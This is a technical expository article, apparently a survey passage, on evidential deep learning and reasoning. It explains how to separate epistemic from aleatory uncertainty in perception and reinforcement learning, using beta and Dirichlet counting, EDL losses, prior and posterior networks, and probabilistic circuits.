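# Evidential learning and reasoning for separating epistemic from aleatory uncertainty in reinforcement learning policies

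## Two kinds of uncertainty in an agent that acts on observations

Evidential learning and evidential reasoning are machine learning methods in which a model outputs both a prediction and a measure of the evidence behind it. An ordinary image classifier outputs one probability for each class it knows. An evidential classifier outputs numbers that work like counts of observations, which distinguish a probability of one half based on ten thousand observations from one based on none. *Evidential Reasoning and Learning* (Cerutti, Kaplan and Şensoy, 2022) surveys the field. Its practical motivation is that people who work with an AI system need to know when to trust its recommendations, since trusting it where it tends to err can be catastrophic. The same need arises inside an automatic system when a camera and the network that interprets its images pass their output to a component that chooses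 what to do. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with that choice.

### States, observations and beliefs

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right; it has to find out by trying. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action, and the value of a state is the total reward it can expect from that state onward if it keeps to the policy. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write the value of a state s under a policy π as

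V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

Here R is the expected immediate reward, T is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In every state, the best policy picks the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value.

All of this assumes a Markov decision process, in which an action may have uncertain effects but the agent always knows its state s. Kaelbling et al. contrast this with a robot navigating an office building. The robot overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. They model such an agent as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation given the action just taken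 and the resulting state. A policy that uses only the latest observation would make the robot act the same way in all places that look alike.

Their remedy is a belief state, a probability for every state the world might be in. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in a state s′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old belief for the effect of the action, O weights the result by how likely the observation is in s′, and the denominator makes the beliefs add up to 1. In their small example, the third of four squares in a row is the goal, and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. An agent that starts with a belief of one third in each non-goal square, moves east and does not see the goal then holds beliefs of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 in the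 four squares. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, its belief in the last square rises to 0.736, so it has located itself fairly well even though every square it saw looked the same.

A misperception is a mismatch between the true state and the state that the agent's observation or perception module indicates. The survey's companion tutorial, *Evidential Reasoning and Learning* (Cerutti and Kaplan, 2022), describes a fatal case. On 7 May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a car under partly automated control crashed into a tractor-trailer after the system classified the trailer's white side as bright sky, and the driver died. Driving on would have been the right action if the road had been open. A policy that chooses the right action for every state can therefore still kill someone if the state it receives is wrong.

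Belief states can deal with this in principle, but calculating them requires a correct observation function, and Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world. A neural network trained on a finite set of images has no such model. Its probabilities may be good where training images were plentiful and worthless elsewhere, and the probabilities alone don't indicate which case applies.

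### What a single probability leaves out

Cerutti and colleagues define aleatory uncertainty as the variability in an experiment's outcome caused by inherently random effects, as in the flip of a fair coin. (Many papers write "aleatoric".) No further information would reduce it, short of the knowledge of every force and position in nature that Laplace imagined his demon to have. They define epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge in the agent that uses the model, which more data can in principle reduce. Machine learning researchers adopted both terms from earlier work on uncertainty in modelling. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces them to two notions of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief.

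*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, whereas no book would tell them how the coin will land.

A single predicted probability doesn't separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. Consider a coin with some probability of heads, called its bias. A Bayesian prediction for the next toss averages over every possible bias, weighted by how credible each one is. If all biases from 0 to 1 are equally credible, the average is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if the coin is certainly fair. The predictions match, even though the bias is unknown in the first case and known in the second, because averaging removes the epistemic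 part. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of another distribution. For the coin, this is a distribution over its bias.

### Learning by counting

The standard choice for two outcomes is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives a bias π a density proportional to π^(a−1) (1−π)^(b−1). A run of m heads and l tails has probability π^m (1−π)^l for a coin of that bias. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, the exponents add, and the result is another beta distribution:

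Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + m, b + l)

So we learn about the coin by adding to the parameters a and b, which act as counts of evidence for heads and tails. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, the usual starting point for someone with no opinion. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and variance ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), which shrinks as the counts grow.

Suppose we start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, and the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The posterior is Beta(8, 4), with a variance of about 0.017. If the coin instead lands heads 7,000 times in 10,000 tosses, the posterior is Beta(7001, 3001), with a variance of about 0.00002. In the table, each toss counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the variance of the next toss is split into two parts. The first is the variance a toss would have if the bias were known, averaged over the possible biases.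 The second is the variance of the bias.

| Tosses seen | Distribution over the bias | Mean | Epistemic part: variance of the bias | Aleatory part: average variance of a toss | Total variance of the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 7 heads in 10 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | 0.017 | 0.205 | 0.222 |
| 7,000 heads in 10,000 | Beta(7001, 3001) | 0.700 | 0.00002 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

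Between the second row and the third, the mean barely changes and the epistemic part almost vanishes, but the next toss stays about as unpredictable as before. Anyone who bets on heads every time will still lose about three tosses in ten. A coin known from the start to be fair would have a total variance of 0.250, the same as in the first row, but all of it would be aleatory. The aleatory column also changes, from 0.167 to 0.210, because it too is an estimate, and while the counts are low it rests on as little data as the other estimates.

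For more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta. It has one parameter for each of K outcomes, α₁ to α_K, and the update again adds to each parameter the number of times its outcome occurred. The mean probability of outcome k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters. Suppose the possible outcomes are a pedestrian, a cyclist and a post, with the uniform prior Dir(1, 1, 1). Observing six pedestrians and three cyclists gives the posterior Dir(7, 4, 1). The mean probabilities are then about 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08, so a post keeps a small probability although none has been observed.

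Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so a perception system can't count repeated observations as it could count tosses of a coin. Evidential deep learning instead trains a network to output the evidence. Counting also assumes the coin stays the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what happens if someone swaps the coin between tosses or a new outcome becomes possible. After a swap, ten thousand tosses of the old coin would still support a very narrow distribution around a bias that no longer applies.

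### Two readings of "more data"

The survey's definition of epistemic uncertainty refers to "additional data samples", which naturally means more training examples. An agent in the middle of a task can also get more data by looking again at the scene in front of it. One kind of data can reduce uncertainty that the other does not reduce at all.

A car's camera captures a frame in fog, with an upright shape ahead that could be a pedestrian or a post. The training set already contains thousands of similar frames, and in 60 per cent of them the shape was a pedestrian. Thousands more would make that percentage more precise but leave this particular shape just as ambiguous, so more training data cannot reduce the uncertainty. The next frame may resolve the uncertainty if the car rolls five metres closer or the fog thins for a second. The reverse is true for an unfamiliar vehicle in perfect daylight.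 A second frame from the same spot adds almost nothing because the first was already clear, while training on a few hundred examples of the vehicle would help a great deal.

The tiger problem, a standard exercise from 1994, isolates the value of another look. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and treasure lies behind the other, with equal probability. The agent may open a door or listen, and, as a software manual on R-universe describes it, each listen costs 1 and points to the wrong door 15 per cent of the time. In the documentation of pomdp_py, a programming library for such problems, the treasure is worth 10 and the tiger costs 100. To open a door at once has an expected reward of −45. After one listen, the door that seems safer is still worth only −6.5. If a second listen agrees with the first, the probability of having the right door rises to about 0.97 and the expected reward to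 about 6.7, which more than covers the 2 spent on listening. An agent that already knows the 15 per cent figure would gain nothing from a million further practice games. (Repeated looks help this much only when their errors are independent. A parked car that stares through the same bank of fog may get the same misleading picture ten times.)

Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly conclude that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting, including the available inputs and the type of model. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly when a second is added, and the uncertainty that counted as aleatory then disappears. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both uncertainties in classifiers, gives a working rule that more samples lower epistemic uncertainty, while more features per sample lower aleatory uncertainty and can raise epistemic uncertainty.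 Another look at a foggy scene adds features to the same sample, so under this rule it lowers aleatory uncertainty.

Researchers also disagree about whether aleatory uncertainty depends on the model. A better network might detect a pedestrian in a foggy image where a weaker one would not. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools of thought. One would call the weaker network's remaining uncertainty aleatory because that type of model can do no better. The other uses the word only when the input lacks the necessary information.

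More training data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which every training example comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, but the task is to predict labels in a second region, where the label always equals a single hidden bit. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the bit, while one example from the second reveals it. This uncertainty is epistemic because knowing the bit would remove it. A car trained only on dry roads is in a roughly similar position when it meets snow. Young concludes that, in practice, a single epistemic number does not distinguish between the need for more data and the need for different data.

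Defining both terms by what training data can remove causes the least trouble. Uncertainty is aleatory if it comes from randomness or ambiguity that more training data of the same kind would not remove, regardless of whether another observation would. It is epistemic if it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which some training data could in principle remove. By these definitions, uncertainty about the foggy shape is aleatory, while uncertainty about the unfamiliar vehicle and Young's hidden bit is epistemic.

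### An agent that can wait

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the source of uncertainty matters because decisions can often be refused or postponed, and some actions reduce uncertainty. Bayesians often argue that the source is irrelevant to a decision, which is reasonable for an agent that must act now and can do nothing else, since it needs only the averaged probability. But an agent that moves through the world usually has other options. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because nearly every action does some of both.

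The source of uncertainty matters a good deal once the car can wait. For the foggy shape, it should slow down and look again. For the unfamiliar vehicle, looking again is mostly wasted time, so the sensible course is to keep well clear or hand control to a person, and to collect training examples later. If the car can clearly see a pedestrian at the kerb but cannot tell whether she will step out, that uncertainty is also aleatory, but a sharper picture may do little to reduce it, so the car needs a wider margin. A perfect split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty would put the fog and the pedestrian's next step in the same category, although only the fog is a good reason to look again.

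Most reinforcement learning work on separating the two uncertainties has focused on reward. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) define both in terms of the reward an agent predicts. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as a very noisy sensor, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the limited information the agent gathered while learning. Their formal setting assumes that the agent fully observes the state at every step, so a misperception like the one in the Florida crash cannot occur. An uncertainty estimate that works well in this setting has therefore not been shown to help when the agent gets the state wrong.

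Two questions remain. The first is whether evidential methods separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, so that the epistemic estimate falls when relevant training data is added and stays high when it is not. The second is whether such estimates keep a policy from acting on inputs it has misperceived. Even if the methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty, a policy could still act on a misperceived input, because a model may assign high evidence to sky when a white trailer looks enough like it.

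## How a classifier is trained to report evidence

An ordinary image classifier ends in a softmax layer, which exponentiates each raw output of the network and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. If every exponentiated value were a hundred times larger, the probabilities would be the same, so they don't show how much evidence supports a prediction. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced evidential deep learning (EDL), which keeps the amounts that softmax divides out. EDL replaces only the network's last layer and the loss, the number that training minimizes.

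### From an image to counts

With K classes, the network turns an image into K raw outputs, and an activation function turns those into numbers that cannot be negative. These numbers are the evidence, e₁ to e_K. Sensoy and colleagues used an activation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding one to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, whose sum is S:

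α_k = e_k + 1

The added ones are the same uniform prior from which the counting of coin tosses started. Three quantities follow for each image:

p̂_k = α_k / S, b_k = e_k / S, u = K / S

The expected probability of class k is p̂_k, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest value. The belief mass b_k is the share of belief assigned to class k based on the evidence, and the vacuity u is the share left unassigned, so the belief masses and the vacuity add up to 1. Sensoy and colleagues took this scheme from subjective logic, a formalism in which an opinion can include unassigned belief. In their example, a classifier with ten classes has a belief of 0.8 in the first class and none in the others. The vacuity is then 0.2, S is 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the first class is 40.

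The network outputs the 40 in a single pass, without counting anything, for an image that may be unlike any other. Whether the number behaves like a count depends entirely on how the network was trained.

### Three readings of a frame

Suppose a robot's perception module sorts each camera frame into three classes: clear, obstacle left and obstacle right. The table gives the output for four sets of evidence, with the classes in that order. The last three columns measure entropy, −Σ p ln p for probabilities p. Entropy is 0 when one class is certain and reaches its maximum of ln 3, about 1.099, when all three are equally likely.

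| Evidence | Probability of "clear" | Vacuity | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (99, 99, 99) | 0.333 | 0.010 | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |
| (57, 0, 0) | 0.967 | 0.050 | 0.169 | 0.155 | 0.014 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 0.333 | 0.048 | 1.099 | 1.083 | 0.016 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities but different vacuity, like the unknown coin and the fair one. In the third row, the module gives a high probability that the way is clear, with 5 per cent of its belief uncommitted.

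The entropy columns are the main alternative to vacuity. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, split the entropy of the expected probabilities into two parts. The first is the expected entropy, which averages over all the sets of class probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution allows, and which people usually read as aleatory uncertainty. The remainder is the mutual information, the amount that knowing the true class probabilities would tell us about the label, and people read it as epistemic uncertainty. For a Dirichlet distribution the expected entropy has an exact formula:

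ψ(S + 1) − Σ p̂_k ψ(α_k + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number n, ψ(n + 1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus a constant, which cancels. With no evidence, all three parameters are 1, so the expected entropy is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1, or 0.833, and the mutual information is 1.099 − 0.833.

Vacuity and mutual information both fall as evidence accumulates, but they treat the no-evidence case differently. Vacuity is then 1, as one would want, while mutual information is only about a quarter of the total uncertainty. The split therefore attributes about three quarters of the uncertainty to randomness in the world, even though the model has no evidence about the world. The first row of the coin table had the same oddity. Vacuity also depends only on the total evidence and ignores how it is divided, so the two measures rank the last two rows in opposite orders. Vacuity is higher for (57,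 0, 0), and mutual information is higher for (20, 20, 20). A rule that stops the robot above some threshold could stop it for either frame, depending on which measure its designer picked.

### What the loss does to a frame

Training compares the output with a label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Sensoy and colleagues take the squared distance between the label y and a set of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, and average it over all possible draws. The average has a simple form:

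L = Σ (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ p̂_k (1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1)

The first sum is the prediction error. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the "variance of the bias" column in the coin table. So training lowers the model's estimate of epistemic uncertainty on every training image, as far as the prediction error allows. Sensoy and colleagues proved that each variance term is smaller than the matching error term, so fitting the label takes priority over reducing variance. They also proved that the error falls when evidence for the correct class rises, and when evidence for the wrong class with the most evidence falls.

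They found that this was not enough. A network trained on handwritten digits may learn that a large circle is evidence for a zero, and then meet a six with the same circle. If such sixes are rare, the lowest total loss may leave the misleading evidence in place. They wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for any image that the network cannot classify correctly, so they added a penalty:

λ_t KL[Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

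The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The vector α̃ is a copy of α with the correct class's parameter reset to 1. The penalty therefore ignores evidence for the correct class and increases as evidence for any other class grows. The next table shows the calculation of each part for a frame labelled "clear", with the penalty at full weight.

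| Evidence | Prediction error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (57, 0, 0), correct | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.003 |
| (0, 0, 0), no evidence | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 |
| (99, 99, 99), balanced | 0.667 | 0.002 | 5.541 | 6.210 |
| (0, 57, 0), misclassified | 1.902 | 0.001 | 5.496 | 7.399 |

For the correctly classified frame, all three parts are close to zero, and ten times as much evidence for "clear" would lower the total further, to about 0.00003. The loss does not limit the evidence to the number of similar frames the network has seen.

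The misclassified frame has a high error and a penalty nearly three times as large as that error. Moving the evidence to the correct class would lower both. If the network can't do that, perhaps because the frame looks just like one with a real obstacle on the left, it can still cut the loss from 7.4 to 0.83 by reducing its evidence to zero.

The penalty can make vacuity misleading for ambiguous frames. Suppose the training set contains many foggy frames that look alike, and a third of them carry each of the three labels. The prediction error for a balanced output is then fixed at 0.667, and the variance falls as evidence grows, so without the penalty the loss is lowest with large, equal amounts of evidence. This is the desired result, since the uncertainty is aleatory and the training data are plentiful. But the penalty applies to evidence for the two incorrect classes, which is two thirds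 of the total whichever label a frame carries. At full weight, the balanced output with the lowest loss has evidence of only about 0.08 for each class and a vacuity of 0.93. With the penalty at a hundredth of its full weight, the best balanced output has evidence of about 14 for each class and a vacuity of 0.07. The frames and labels are the same in both cases, but a designer who reads vacuity as epistemic uncertainty would conclude from the full-weight result that the training set contained hardly any foggy frames.

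Cerutti and colleagues present the effect as part of the design, in which the network learns to report epistemic uncertainty about ambiguous inputs. This is a strange aim for a method meant to separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. The effect also appears in practice. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2025) trained an EDL classifier on clean digits and deliberately ambiguous ones, such as shapes halfway between a 7 and a 9, then tested it on pictures of clothing. Its epistemic uncertainty estimates for the ambiguous digits overlapped heavily with those for the clothing, even though it had trained on the ambiguous digits. Some clean digits also received high estimates.

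The weight λ_t is min(1, t/10), where t counts epochs, or passes through the training set, so the penalty starts weak and reaches full strength at the tenth epoch. Sensoy and colleagues added this annealing because an early network misclassifies most images, and a full penalty would push its evidence to zero before it could learn to classify them. There is no fixed rule for the schedule. *probly* (2026), a description of a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, lists a final weight of 1.0 reached over 100 epochs for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the much larger ImageNet, the final weight is 0.01 after 5 epochs. Given the foggy frames example, this hundredfold difference in weight probably matters, and vacuities from two classifiers trained with different weights are not on a common scale.

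### The rotated digit

In the best-known demonstration of EDL, Sensoy and colleagues trained softmax and evidential versions of a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without any rotated examples. They then rotated an image of a 1 in steps through 180 degrees. The softmax version classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability in both ranges. In the evidential version, the class probabilities dropped sharply after about 50 degrees and the vacuity rose.

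The contrast is real, and it made the idea easy to grasp in 2018. But the demonstration uses one image of one digit, and a 1 lying on its side does not look much like any other digit. It does not test a case like an upside-down 6, where a network would probably find plenty of evidence for a 9. It also does not include an ambiguous digit of a kind common in the training set, so it cannot show whether high vacuity means unfamiliarity or ambiguity.

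Their larger experiments have a similar gap. They trained networks on MNIST and tested them on images of letters, and trained others on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on the remaining five. In both cases EDL's predictions were closer to maximum entropy than those of Bayesian networks, ensembles and a standard softmax network, while its accuracy on familiar images stayed competitive, at 99.3 per cent for the digits and 83 per cent for the photographs. The other methods don't produce a vacuity, so Sensoy and colleagues scored every method by the entropy of its expected probabilities. This usefully showed that EDL was less confident about unfamiliar images. But that entropy is 1.099 in both of the first two rows of the robot's table, so a method that confused ignorance with ambiguity could have done just as well.

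### Other places to get the evidence

Training with the 2018 loss uses labelled examples but no unfamiliar images. It relies on the network producing low evidence for unfamiliar images without being trained to do so. Several groups have tried to improve on this.

Malinin and Gales train on unfamiliar images directly. Their prior network also outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but its loss has a different target for each kind of input. The target for a familiar image is a sharp distribution around the correct class, with a total count the designer sets in advance. The target for an unfamiliar image is the flat distribution, with all parameters equal to 1. A familiar but ambiguous image should get a sharp distribution around equal probabilities, like the second row of the robot's table. Malinin and Gales call the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs "distributional" and treat it as a third kind.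 Training data from the unfamiliar region would remove it, so it is epistemic by the definitions used here.

They scored the networks by the area under a curve, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfectly separating familiar from foreign images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and photographs of house numbers as the foreign one, the prior network scored 98.5 and the best alternative they tried scored 90.8. When the foreign images came from Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs of objects are more like those in CIFAR-10, the scores were 94.6 and 89.2.

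In a further test, strong noise was added to MNIST during both training and testing, which made the digits hard to read, and the network had to distinguish them from characters of other alphabets. Detection based on mutual information fell to 22.3, far below chance, so this supposedly epistemic measure tended to rank the familiar noisy digits as more unfamiliar than the other characters. Detection based on differential entropy, which measures how flat the Dirichlet distribution is, stayed at 99.8. Both measures were computed from the same network's output, so a good second-order distribution can still give a bad epistemic estimate if the wrong measure is used to summarise it.

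The weakness of prior networks is that they need unfamiliar images for training, and nobody can collect examples of everything a robot might meet. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the true distribution of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, so training has to use a different real dataset or synthetic points at the edge of the familiar data. Şensoy and others chose synthetic data in 2020. According to the survey by Cerutti and colleagues, they combined a variational autoencoder with a generative adversarial network to produce out-of-distribution images automatically during EDL training. This removes the need to choose an auxiliary dataset, and Cerutti and colleagues rate the resulting estimates as excellent on well-known benchmarks. However, the generated images may not resemble what goes wrong on a road.

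Posterior networks avoid foreign images altogether by estimating how common an input is. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced them in *Posterior Network* (2020), and Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, simplified the design. An encoder first compresses the image into a short list of numbers, its latent representation z. A second component, a normalising flow, learns the probability density of z over the training set. The evidence for the image is

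n = N × density(z)

where N is a fixed budget. A separate layer predicts the class probabilities, and the final Dirichlet distribution combines them with a prior in proportion to their evidence. (The 2020 version needed one density for each class, while the later one needs only one in total.) A density must integrate to 1, so raising it around the training images lowers it everywhere else. The evidence can't be high for every input, and this constraint has no counterpart in the 2018 loss.

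In the later design, the evidence provably goes to zero as an input moves infinitely far from the training data, under mild conditions on the network. Tests of the 2020 design show why this property is useful. An ensemble of networks trained on MNIST scored 96.8 out of 100 at detecting pictures of clothing when their pixel values were on the usual scale, but 37.7 when the pixels kept their original, much larger values. Posterior networks scored 100 on the unscaled pictures.

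Mistakes on camera images rarely involve inputs far from the training data, though. The white trailer in the Florida crash had ordinary pixel values. If an encoder has learned only the features that separate sky from vehicles in its training set, it may place the trailer where it places bright sky, and the density there is high. The proof doesn't cover this case because the input isn't far from the training data. Yoon and Kim also object that density is hard to estimate accurately when the representation has many dimensions.

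### Changes to the classifier since 2018

Some recent work repairs a defect in the training itself. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) showed in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* that an image with zero evidence for every class produces no learning signal. With ReLU, a negative raw output becomes zero evidence, and a small change to that output leaves the evidence at zero, so the loss has zero gradient even though the correct label is available. When they trained an evidential network on four digits, it learned two, gave the other two zero evidence for every class, and stayed at 50 per cent accuracy. A softmax network learned all four within a few steps. The KL penalty worsens the problem by pushing images towards the zero-evidence region, from which they can't return.

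They compared other activations, including the exponential function, which never reaches zero. They also added a term, weighted by the vacuity, that raises the raw output of the correct class mostly where evidence is scarce. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on datasets of 10, 100 and 200 classes.

| Dataset | ReLU | Exponential | Exponential with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.50 | 95.24 | 95.44 |
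| CIFAR-100 | 55.50 | 75.76 | 76.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 33.08 | 90.01 | 90.63 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from changing the activation. The new term adds only 0.2 to 0.6 of a point, though it matters more when the penalty is strong. With a penalty weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-100, the ordinary evidential model's accuracy fell to 34.3 per cent, while the version with the new term stayed at about 70 per cent. The ordinary model looked well calibrated, with a gap of 1.6 per cent between its confidence and its accuracy, because it had learned little and its confidence was correspondingly low. The more accurate model had a gap of 26.4 per cent because it was right much more often than its probabilities implied.

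In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues chose a squared-error loss over two logarithmic losses, which they found produced excessive belief and less stable training. Pandey and colleagues got better accuracy with the logarithmic losses and used one of them, log S minus the logarithm of the correct class's parameter, in most of their experiments.

Yoon and Kim change the distribution instead. The usual Dirichlet distribution in evidential learning has no parameter below 1, so it has at most one peak. For a shape halfway between a 7 and a 9, it can favour a mixture of the two, but it can't represent "surely a 7 or surely a 9". Their flexible EDL predicts weights p and a number τ alongside the usual α. It uses p to weight a combination of K Dirichlet distributions, each with τ added to the parameter of a different class. The result can have a separate peak for each plausible digit. This partly meets a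 goal described in the survey, that a classifier of cats, dogs and wolves should be able to commit belief to "dog or wolf" without choosing between them. Flexible EDL also replaces the KL penalty with the squared distance between p and the label.

Flexible EDL's gains are large over the original method but mixed over its best successors. Yoon and Kim scored detection of foreign images by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is again perfect. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and images of house numbers as the foreign set, flexible EDL scored 91.2, the 2018 method 79.1, and DAEDL, a density-based variant, 85.5. With CIFAR-100 as the foreign set, flexible EDL and DAEDL were almost level, at 88.4 and 88.2.

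On the mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, flexible EDL scored 99.8 at detecting clothing, and the 2018 method scored 92.2. The largest softmax probability, which doesn't use evidence, scored 98.1. When Yoon and Kim fixed p and τ to make the distribution an ordinary Dirichlet again, their method scored 97.9. The flexible distribution therefore accounts for about two of the 7.6 points between flexible EDL and the 2018 method. The rest presumably comes from Yoon and Kim's other changes, including the exponential activation and a limit on how much small changes in the input can change the network's output. They acknowledge that their method still does not fully separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty.

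Other proposals adjust the prior or the penalty. With 1,000 classes, adding 1 to each class's evidence contributes 1,000 to S. Evidence of 57 for one class then gives it a probability of 0.055, with a vacuity of 0.95, whereas the same evidence in the robot's three-class module gave a probability of 0.967 and a vacuity of 0.05. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the fixed 1s with a prior whose total weight, W, can be adjusted, so the uncertainty becomes W/S. An earlier method, R-EDL, made a similar change and removed the variance term from the loss.

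Researchers disagree about the penalty. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the loss from a standard method of approximate Bayesian inference and penalizes evidence for all classes, including the correct one, to restrain overconfidence. Re-EDL (2025) removes the penalty on the grounds that foreign images are easier to detect without it. Pandey and colleagues found that without the penalty, their CIFAR-100 model placed every test image in the low-vacuity range.

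*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt, perhaps unintentionally. It replaces the average loss over the Dirichlet distribution with an ordinary loss at the distribution's mean, and proves that the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(S + 1). With this loss, an ordinary softmax classifier is a special case whose Dirichlet parameters are the exponentiated outputs with nothing added. On a dataset of spoken commands, the simplified versions were about as accurate as EDL and about as good at withholding doubtful answers.

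A loss that depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet distribution has the same value for parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100), so ordinary training leaves the total count undetermined, as Malinin and Gales had already pointed out. If a classifier trained this way abstains on uncertain inputs as well as EDL does, good performance at abstaining is weak evidence that EDL has learned to estimate its epistemic uncertainty.

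## How uncertain probabilities are carried through logical reasoning

An evidential classifier evaluates one statement at a time, such as "the left half of the corridor is clear." A safety rule usually combines several statements. For example, a designer might let a robot move forward only if both halves of the corridor are clear. If the probability of each statement is uncertain, the probability that both are true is uncertain too, and the robot needs a measure of that uncertainty. The survey by Cerutti and colleagues presents evidential reasoning as a set of methods for calculating the uncertainty of such conclusions.

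### From a rule to a circuit

In the survey's example, an alarm goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake, and never otherwise. The alarm is ringing, and we want the probability of a burglary.

One way to get the probability of a burglary when the alarm is ringing is to list every combination of the three statements "alarm", "burglary" and "earthquake". Of the eight combinations, three fit a ringing alarm: both causes, only a burglary, and only an earthquake. We multiply the probabilities within each of these combinations, add up the results, and work out what share of the total comes from combinations that include a burglary. But each new statement doubles the length of the list, and no known algorithm does this kind of counting efficiently for every rule.

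The usual remedy is to compile the rule. A program rewrites it once, in advance, as a circuit in which every "and" becomes a multiplication and every "or" an addition. Write b for the probability of a burglary and e for the probability of an earthquake. The two combinations that include a burglary merge into one branch, and the circuit calculates

P(alarm) = b + (1 − b) e

With b = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the probability of the alarm is 0.28. The probability of a burglary given the alarm is b/0.28, or about 0.357.

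An "or" can become a plain addition only if its branches can't be true together, a condition called determinism. The second branch contains 1 − b so that a night with both a burglary and an earthquake isn't counted twice. An "and" can become a multiplication only if its branches share no variable, which is called decomposability. ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, a review of the field, adds a third condition, smoothness, which requires the branches of every "or" to contain the same variables. A circuit that meets all three can answer many kinds of query exactly in polynomial time. Compiling the circuit is the hard part, and it happens before the robot needs an answer.

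### One multiplication by moment matching

The inputs b and e are the leaves of the circuit. So far each has been a single number, but nobody knows the exact probability of a burglary. In *Handling epistemic and aleatory uncertainties in probabilistic circuits*, Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) put a beta distribution on each leaf instead. They use Beta(2, 18) for burglary and Beta(2, 8) for earthquake, with means of 0.1 and 0.2. Uniform priors would update to these distributions after one burglary in 18 nights and one earthquake in 8 nights. A leaf's distribution can also come from an evidential classifier or a human expert. For instance, an analyst's "unlikely, with low confidence" becomes a beta distribution with a low mean and a large variance.

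The product or sum of two beta-distributed quantities does not usually have a beta distribution, and after a few steps the exact distribution has no convenient formula. Moment matching replaces the exact distribution of each result with the beta distribution that has the same mean and variance.

Suppose the probability that the left half of the corridor is clear has the distribution Beta(8, 2), and so, independently, does the probability for the right half. Each has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 16/1100, about 0.0145. The mean of the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For independent X and Y, the variance of the product is

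var[XY] = var[X] E[Y]² + var[Y] E[X]² + var[X] var[Y]

which here is 0.0093 + 0.0093 + 0.0002, or about 0.0188. A beta distribution with mean m and variance v has parameters that add up to

S = m(1 − m)/v − 1

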